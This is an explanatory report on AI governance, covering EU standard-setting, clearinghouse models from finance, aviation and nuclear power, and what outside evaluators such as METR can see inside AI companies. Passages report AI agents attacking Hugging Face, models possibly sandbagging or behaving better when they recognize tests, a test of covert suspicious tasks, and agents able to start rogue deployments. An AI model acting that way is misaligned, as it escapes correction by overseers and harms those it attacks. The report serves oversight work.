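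The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributed the delay to the complexity of the work, limited resources and the difficulty of reaching agreement in such a large committee.

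In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC gave up some of their usual safeguards to save time. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups made final comments. Anyone could still comment on the drafts through the national bodies during a public enquiry. But if the outcome was positive, a draft could skip the final vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a flaw that a commenter had correctly identified.

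JTC 21's first harmonised standard, EN 18286, came out in October 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's listing in the Official Journal on 19 October. The other standards were still in development. EU legislators had already postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready.

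None of this work directly covers frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice, but the European Parliament's researchers note that developers are presumed to comply only if they follow harmonised standards.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 of them from online profiles and other public sources. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 16 per cent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 per cent from civil society. The investigators found four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM.

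Several participants told the group that companies had people in more than one national delegation. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries raising their hands and making similar points. "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager," the expert said. If this account is accurate, the practice resembles the steel producers' tactic, though these participants presumably understood the discussion.

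The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. In its reply, the European Commission cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But a year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied most participants. The survey and the investigation may both be skewed, because the survey depended on who answered it and the investigation on who advertised their work online. Some of the survey's "independents" might also be people the investigators counted as consultants.

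Even the Commission cannot tell from JTC 21's records whether one company dominates a meeting. The membership list on the committee's internal platform names the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. A code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing who else took part. In *Allied Tube*, a court could count the recruits and learn who had paid for them, but outsiders have no comparable way to check a JTC 21 meeting.

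Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good argument against banning such companies, but it does not justify keeping participants' employers secret. The Commission said that someone would first have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the two bodies' commercial interests.

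The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, because the European Commission monitors the work and reviews the substance of each standard before approving it (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

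Anthropic's certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard requires an organization to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and audit itself. It also lists 38 controls, and a company must justify leaving any of them out. A certifier can check all of this without deciding how dangerous a model is, because the standard sets no limit on a model's dangerous abilities.

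In July 2025, six months after Anthropic received its certificate, ISO and the IEC published a companion standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006. It covers what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. It supplements an older standard for certifiers of all management systems, which requires a certifier to wait at least two years before certifying a system it has consulted on.

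The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system and concluded that it could not. It found that the standard and the Act define risk in fundamentally different ways. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organization's own objectives, while in the Act it is the probability and severity of harm. A company could carefully manage the danger to its own business and still expose other people to harm.

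Roberts and Ziosi (2025) interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and found that take-up of international AI standards has been low so far, except for ISO/IEC 42001. In some industries a dominant buyer, such as a large retailer, can make its suppliers get certified. Customers for AI models are spread across the economy, so Roberts and Ziosi expect individual buyers to have less power over developers.

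### Standards for testing models

A laboratory can decide in advance what a safe battery must withstand, but a language model is harder to test because people can use it in countless ways and its answers vary. In July 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published an outline for a standard on testing and evaluating AI. The *Outline* (2025) proposes common definitions and a method for choosing tests, but leaves out detailed technical requirements because the field is changing too quickly. It also warns that many results will show only how likely a behaviour is.

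NIST calls this kind of document a "zero draft". Once the full text is written, NIST plans to send it to an American committee led by the private sector, which can propose it to ISO and the IEC. From then on, NIST will have no more influence than an ordinary contributor. In August 2026, NIST's project page still listed the testing document as an outline. ANSI (2026) reported that the first zero draft, released in July 2026, covered public documentation of models and datasets. NIST published a separate draft framework for evaluating AI systems in August and took comments until October.

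The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a nonprofit that AI companies support, asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models and to draw on the Forum's own technical reports. The technical case for separate guidance was reasonable, because a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays has few possible outputs, while a general-purpose model might help with anything from cooking to cyberattacks. But if NIST followed the advice, AI companies would have supplied much of the material for the standard that auditors will use to test them.

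Governments can also write guidance themselves. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The network's *Best Practice* covers automated tests, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, try to get the model's best performance, and compare automated grades with human judgements on a sample.

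The guidance does not cover attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or tests of how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. It also excludes tests of agents, though it refers readers to other guidance on them. In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute.

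### Speed, expertise and control

Roberts and Ziosi suggest dividing the work by how quickly it goes out of date. Established standards bodies would handle well-understood, "trailing-edge" problems, and newer, faster organizations would write the detailed technical specifications. Their case study was about bias in language models, so the proposal is less certain for catastrophic risks, but it fits the experience of JTC 21 and NIST. Rules on an auditor's independence, record-keeping and handling of errors could last for years, but a list of dangerous abilities to test for could be out of date within months. A committee that needs three years to publish a standard should therefore not be in charge of that list.

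When a government waits for a standard before enforcing a law, companies that dislike the law benefit from slow progress. No one has shown that companies deliberately stalled JTC 21, but legislators could remove the incentive to stall by setting a default rule that applies if the committee misses its deadline. The AI Act comes close to this by letting the Commission write its own "common specifications". The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to use this power, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

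The legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want the Commission to use common specifications for politically contentious digital products, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. This would take the drafting away from committees that companies can influence. But companies would still lobby the Commission, and in the United States the doctrine that failed to protect Allied would normally protect lobbying of a government agency.

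JTC 21 shows that a public authority can use companies' knowledge and still judge the result. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all its drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can refuse to list a finished standard, and EU governments and the European Parliament can object to one after it is listed. But a refusal leaves the law without a standard until someone writes a better one. For the threat of refusal to be credible, the reviewing authority needs enough experts of its own to write the replacement.

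## What do industry clearinghouses learn from their members, and whom do they tell?

A clearinghouse gets its information from the companies in its industry, including some that they would not willingly show a competitor or a regulator. A standards committee, by contrast, can write rules for an industry without access to any company's internal information.

A financial clearinghouse guarantees trades between its members. It sees their positions, meaning the trades they have not yet settled, because all the members share the loss if one fails. An information clearinghouse collects reports of accidents, near misses or attacks, promises to protect the people who send them, and passes on the lessons, but has no money at stake. American nuclear plants exchange information in confidence through an organization whose members also pay for one another's accidents.

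### How a financial clearinghouse shares losses

Suppose one bank agrees to make payments to another for ten years, in amounts that depend on interest rates. Each bank has to worry that the other will fail before the ten years are up. If both belong to a clearinghouse, their contract is replaced with two, one between the clearinghouse and each bank. The clearinghouse does the same for every trade its members send it, so each member has to worry only about whether the clearinghouse can pay.

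The clearinghouse protects itself by collecting margin. At least once a day it revalues every position, then takes money from members whose positions have lost value and pays those whose positions have gained. It also holds a deposit from each member, in case prices move further while it is closing out a failed member's positions. Under international standards, the deposit should cover at least 99 per cent of the losses the clearinghouse might expect in that time. To calculate the deposit, the clearinghouse has to know everything the member has traded through it. Members also pay into a default fund, which covers losses larger than a failed member's margin.

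As an illustration, suppose a member fails and closing out its positions costs $500 million.

| Who pays | Amount | Loss still uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The failed member, from its margin | $300 million | $200 million |
| The failed member, from its share of the default fund | $50 million | $150 million |
| The clearinghouse, from its own capital | $20 million | $130 million |
| The other members, from their shares of the default fund | $130 million | None |

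The other members lose $130 million because of a failure they did not cause. The possibility of such a loss gives them a reason to want strict margin rules for everyone, and they can usually press for those rules through a committee that advises the clearinghouse on risk. Members do not see one another's positions, but the clearinghouse does, and its government supervisors can too.

When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the London clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet had to close out interest-rate contracts with a face value of about $9 trillion. Other member banks sent traders to help, and Lehman's margin covered the whole cost. Ten years later, a Norwegian electricity trader named Einar Aas defaulted at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. His margin fell short by €114 million, of which Nasdaq Clearing paid €7 million from its own capital and the other members paid €107 million. Sweden's financial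 regulator investigated and fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor. The members had a lot to lose, but that had not ensured the margin was high enough.

A clearinghouse also knows only about the trades its members send to it. The investment firm Archegos made its bets through private contracts with several banks, and none of them could see the total. When Archegos collapsed in 2021, the banks together lost more than $10 billion. A clearinghouse also has little reason to ask how a member treats its customers, unless that affects whether the member can pay.

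### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to collect the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

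A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA a report on a form with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts may call for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person, send back the strip as proof that the report arrived, and keep no record of the name. They alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and put many of the anonymized reports in a public database.

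The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a reported mistake in some other way, it will waive the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. This gives pilots a personal reason to report, which few employees of an AI company would have if they saw a safety test go wrong.

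Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports does not measure how common a hazard is. A warning can also reach the right agency and have no effect. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Federal investigators found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Pilots had been reporting close encounters there for much longer. The FAA had the authority to move the helicopter route but did not use that authority until after the crash.

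### Sharing cyber threats

American banks, hospitals, electricity companies and other organisations exchange warnings about hackers through information sharing and analysis centres. The first followed a 1998 directive from President Clinton. A member that detects an attack can send its centre the internet addresses or malicious files involved, with a colour code showing how widely the centre may share them. Other members can then block the same attack.

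Companies worry that a report could lead to a lawsuit or a fine, partly because the data often includes personal or proprietary information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduced that risk. The Act lets companies voluntarily share threat information with the government and one another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025). *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that companies that meet the Act's conditions are protected from liability and antitrust claims. The information they send the government is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

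These protections have become unreliable. They lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods, with further brief gaps. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Industry groups have warned that companies would share less if the law lapsed (Defense One, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

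Legal protection does not guarantee that anyone will share. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system for exchanging signs of attack. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the volume of information shared through it had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, while the law was in force. Much of the drop came from one federal agency that stopped contributing.

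### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water, but they found the open valve in time. Engineers at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn the owners of similar plants. No warning reached the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a similar valve stuck open in March 1979. They also cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

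In December 1979, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A presidential commission had just called on the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Every company with a working nuclear plant joined. The members pay for INPO, and their executives make up its board.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes employees of other power companies, who know from experience how a well-run plant operates. They watch the operators at work and in a simulator, follow maintenance crews, read records and interview staff. They can criticize habits that break no regulation, such as a careless handover between shifts. INPO then presents its findings to the company's chief executive, expects a plan for fixing the problems, and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

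The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's fear that an accident at any plant could turn the public against every plant. INPO keeps its ratings from the public, but Rees described closed meetings where the industry's chief executives learned how each other's plants had been rated. An executive whose plant had a poor rating had to face others whose businesses he was putting at risk. Rees thought this pressure was one of INPO's most powerful tools.

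Plant owners also have money at stake in one another's safety. They jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law requires each plant to buy private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. This works much like a default fund, except that the owners pay only after an accident. In return, the law limits their total liability.

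### The regulator behind INPO

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine a nuclear plant or shut it down, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can do both. Rees argued that INPO depended on the NRC's power, because a company that ignored INPO could expect trouble with the government. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers, can itself fine a firm or expel it.

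In March 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had repeatedly promised to improve. In early 1988 INPO's president sent the company a scathing letter that blamed its senior management, and the company's chief executive and its president both left soon afterwards. Few private inspectors could have had that effect on a large company, but INPO's confidential criticism had achieved little until the NRC closed the plant.

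The NRC has at times left too much to INPO. In the 1980s it relied on INPO to accredit plants' training programmes and issued only a policy statement of its own. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough, because Congress had told the NRC to set binding requirements.

### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants improved a great deal after 1980. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. In 1980 the plants produced 56 per cent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, and by the early 2000s about 90 per cent.

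It is hard to know how much of this was INPO's doing. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers had raised plants' operating performance by about 10 per cent, so some of the later improvement came from the owners' pursuit of profit. Because every plant belonged to INPO, no one can compare members with non-members.

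After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. For its first decade, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had reduced their pollution more slowly than companies that had not joined. Their finding fits Rees's view that peer pressure needs to be backed by inspection and a credible threat, though it does not measure INPO's effect.

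INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

### What INPO keeps secret

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot look up its INPO rating or read the inspection team's report. INPO says plant employees would tell inspectors less if their remarks might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In 1984 a campaign group asked the NRC for reports that INPO had given the agency in confidence. In the resulting case, a federal appeals court held in 1992 that an agency may withhold commercial information that a company has volunteered if the company would not normally make it public.

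INPO's secrecy does less harm than it might because the NRC inspects the plants itself and publishes most of its results. Residents can learn a good deal about a plant without INPO's help. If INPO were the only inspector, residents would have to trust an organization that the plants' owners fund and govern.

Other industries have found INPO difficult to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. The commission warned that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear plants and guard more of their technology. It also wanted the institute to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, but in 2011 the industry founded its Center for Offshore Safety as part of that organization.

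### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest AI equivalent is an agreement to share safety information that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members can report three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as prompts that get around a safeguard; attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

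The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine safety or security purposes for which a company may use the information it receives. They include testing models, improving safeguards and training models to fix known safety gaps. These limits should make companies more willing to share information. But a company that learns what a rival's model can do cannot easily ignore this when planning its own products, and it would be hard to prove that the company had broken the limits.

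In a February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged information about vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance on how models should handle requests that could serve either harmful or legitimate ends. The update did not give the number of reports members had sent or describe any particular flaw they had fixed. A comment in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how it is enforced.

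Participation is also limited. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) lists the Forum's six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers.

Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that new models' ability to carry out cyberattacks had followed a long-standing trend, but that policymakers had not been very aware of it. By then the companies had been able to warn one another about dangerous abilities through the Forum for more than a year. The Forum also publishes general information, and many developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, but policymakers were still surprised. Meserole wanted the government to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to give clearer guidance on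 what competition law allows rivals to tell one another.

The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from any legal duty to report serious incidents. It argues that companies would share less if sharing could trigger such a duty, and that near misses usually belong in the voluntary channel. Experience in aviation supports the first claim. But NASA is independent of the airlines and publishes many of the near misses it learns about, while the Forum is supported by industry and shares them privately among its members. The Forum also wants companies to help define which incidents they must report. If the definition is narrow, the public will hear about few of the warnings that come before a disaster.

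### Gold Eagle

By mid-2026, AI models could find previously unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. On 2 June, President Trump ordered the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they were real, and decide which to fix first (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

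The clearinghouse opened on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and prioritizing reports of software flaws. A month later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched a tool that screens reports and removes duplicates (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Reports that meet CISA's requirements go to an existing platform, which a centre at Carnegie Mellon University built and runs. There, the finder of a flaw and the software's maker can work on a repair before criminals learn about the flaw.

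Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first.

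At the end of July, lawyers at K&L Gates noted that the government had not explained how it would keep reports confidential. They also warned companies not to assume that the 2015 Act protects reports that pass through a university's platform. If the Act lapses on 11 December, five months after Gold Eagle opened, companies will lose its protection for any new reports.

Gold Eagle was not designed to oversee AI developers. A company could use its model to report thousands of flaws in other companies' software without revealing anything about its own failed safety tests. A separate part of the June order invites developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. This access is voluntary too, and the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

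### Do AI companies share one another's losses?

AI companies share some of the fear that brought nuclear plant operators together. If one company's model caused a disaster, legislators might restrict all of them, and customers might turn against the whole technology. Each company therefore has some interest in its rivals' safety, which helps explain why they exchange warnings through the Forum.

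But an AI company can also gain from a rival's trouble. In 1979 most American power companies had a local monopoly, so a company in Georgia could not use the Three Mile Island accident to win customers in Pennsylvania. It risked little by letting a visiting engineer watch its control room. AI companies sell to many of the same customers, who can switch within days if one company has to withdraw a model. A rival's employees who inspected a frontier developer would also see research that could help their own company catch up. An AI version of INPO would therefore need its own permanent inspectors, with limits on how soon they could go to work for a developer.

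AI companies also have no joint insurer or default fund, so one company's accident does not automatically cost the others anything. Cristian Trout argued in 2024 that frontier developers should have to carry insurance for catastrophic harm, under rules modelled on those for nuclear power. Legislators could go further and require every developer to contribute after a catastrophe, as reactor owners must. If six companies each had to pay up to $5 billion when any one of them caused a catastrophe, each would have a strong reason to ask what the other five were doing.

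Sharing losses in this way would have its own problems. When a bank misses a payment to a clearinghouse, everyone can agree that it has defaulted. It could take years to establish that an AI model caused a disaster, and the companies would share an interest in disputing the cause because they would all have to pay. A clearinghouse also calculates margin from daily prices, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes. An insurer would have to base its premiums on inspections, as the nuclear insurer does with INPO's ratings, so inspectors would first need enough access to carry them out.

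## What can outside evaluators see inside AI companies today?

Outside evaluators see what each AI company agrees to show them. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field at the end of 2025, found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few could test a model before its release, and very few could study its internal workings or the company's own records.

Each step up this ladder lets an evaluator check something they would otherwise have to take on trust.

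### Public use

An evaluator with an ordinary account can show that a danger exists but will struggle to rule one out. If the evaluator gets a public model to explain how to make a nerve agent, other people can presumably do the same. But a refusal shows only that the safeguards held that time.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that a product's safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. Limits on how many questions a user may send can also leave too few answers for reliable statistics. Any warning comes after the company has released the model.

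Testers may also take a legal risk, because trying to defeat a safeguard can break a company's terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop wanted legal protection for outside testers. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that it was unclear whom to warn about a flaw that affects both a model's developer and the businesses using the model in their products.

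### Early access

An evaluator with early access can test a model before the public can use it. The company may switch off the filters that block harmful requests, or supply a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse them. This gives evaluators a better idea of what someone could do with the model if they got past its safeguards or stole it.

Evaluators often have little time to test a model. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who finds nothing in a week can say only that the model failed the tests it took, and someone with months to improve the prompts and tools might still get it to succeed. The company could also change the model between the test and the release, and an evaluator who can only send it questions may not notice.

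### Reasoning and internals

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies often show customers only a summary. The full text can help an evaluator tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it held back.

This reasoning is a less reliable guide if the company has trained the model to make it look harmless. METR ran into this problem when it examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the models' reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, which METR could not have discovered from the reasoning alone.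 Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

Deeper technical access comes in two forms. With "grey-box" access, an evaluator sees some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. This can make a test more precise by showing how close the model came to a different answer. With "white-box" access, the evaluator can examine all of the model's internal activity and train the model further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Brundage and colleagues found that both forms remained very rare.

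Even complete access to a model reveals little about the company that runs it. An evaluator could study every number inside a model without learning who can copy it or whether anyone monitors what it does.

### Company records and staff

Internal records can show whether a company followed its own rules before releasing a model, and can reveal models that an evaluator did not know about. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the company, because a developer also runs research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product.

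An evaluator who tested only OpenAI's products would have missed the model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that this model was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated before its release, also took part, but Wijk and colleagues attribute only about 5 per cent of the activity to it.

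Evaluators can interview staff to check whether they agree with the company's official account. During its 2025 review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as whether the model had ever deliberately performed badly on a test. It then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, which Anthropic has not made public. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published its review, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is sound and would be more convincing if the evaluator picked the employees at random.

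### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor can write an equally confident report after three weeks of asking a model questions or three years inside the company. To show the difference, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rate how much an audit can establish and how much it relies on the company's word. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

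| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, and some internal information about it | Any deliberate concealment, or a gap between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, and staff from several departments | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
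| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models and their internals, and any decision or process | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections of buildings | Entirely new methods of evasion, or computer chips that someone has secretly altered | Several million dollars a year |

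At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts what the company says, so the audit can catch mistakes but probably not lies. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and compares its written policies with what staff do, which can expose carelessness or selectively chosen results. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need that level of certainty to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

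They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, given enough investment.

Brundage and colleagues counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of them worked at METR, so they were partly judging their own organization's work. The classification still seems fair because METR saw unpublished evidence about a small group of models over about ten weeks but could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind them.

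### METR's agreements with the companies in 2026

METR's access has improved since that review. In 2026 it published three major pieces of work, each of which describes the terms on which it was done. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* dealt with Claude Opus 4.6, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies, and Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack.

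| Work | Who set the scope | What the company could do to the publication | What the public did not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 review | Anthropic's report supplied the claims, and METR asked its own questions about them | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review | Five passages of Anthropic's report and some of its private answers |
| Four-company assessment | METR, after discussion with the companies | Redact or anonymize its own information, or withdraw before approving any disclosure | METR's private report to each company, and details the companies removed |
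| Hugging Face investigation | METR and OpenAI agreed the questions, and OpenAI set the dates | Redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Most of the agents' original reasoning, and some figures |

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic argued in a report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. METR received the full text and a draft of Anthropic's internal review on 11 February 2026. Over the next few weeks, the company answered more than two dozen questions.

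Some of the answers reassured METR and others worried it. One of Anthropic's tests measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious task without attracting attention. Anthropic privately disclosed that the test had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less concerned about that ability but slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

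METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that the model might have recognized Anthropic's safety tests as tests and behaved better as a result. It also thought that a survey of 16 employees, the main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, could not reliably detect a dangerous new ability. METR was more confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It also relied partly on public experience in its later review of Anthropic's research-automation claims.

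Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones from its updated review. METR published both versions, so readers can see what the company fixed after METR objected.

Anthropic did not use its veto. METR rephrased one point to reveal less about how the company had trained the model, and says the change did not affect any major conclusion. But a veto can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know the company could block the whole review over one unwelcome sentence. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact secrets but not block a review.

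### The assessment of four companies

Two months later METR published a study under terms closer to that goal. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given it access to their most capable internal models, including the full chain of thought, and unpublished information about how their staff used AI agents and how the company monitored those agents. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

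None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only minor changes in response. The study went further than a typical AAL-1 audit because it looked at the companies' internal use of AI and was not tied to a particular product release. It fell short of AAL-2 because it covered a single month and METR depended heavily on what the companies chose to tell it.

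The agreements also let any company withdraw silently before it had approved the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then left. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It objected to redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its findings. A reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator depends more on the relationship than the company does on the evaluation.

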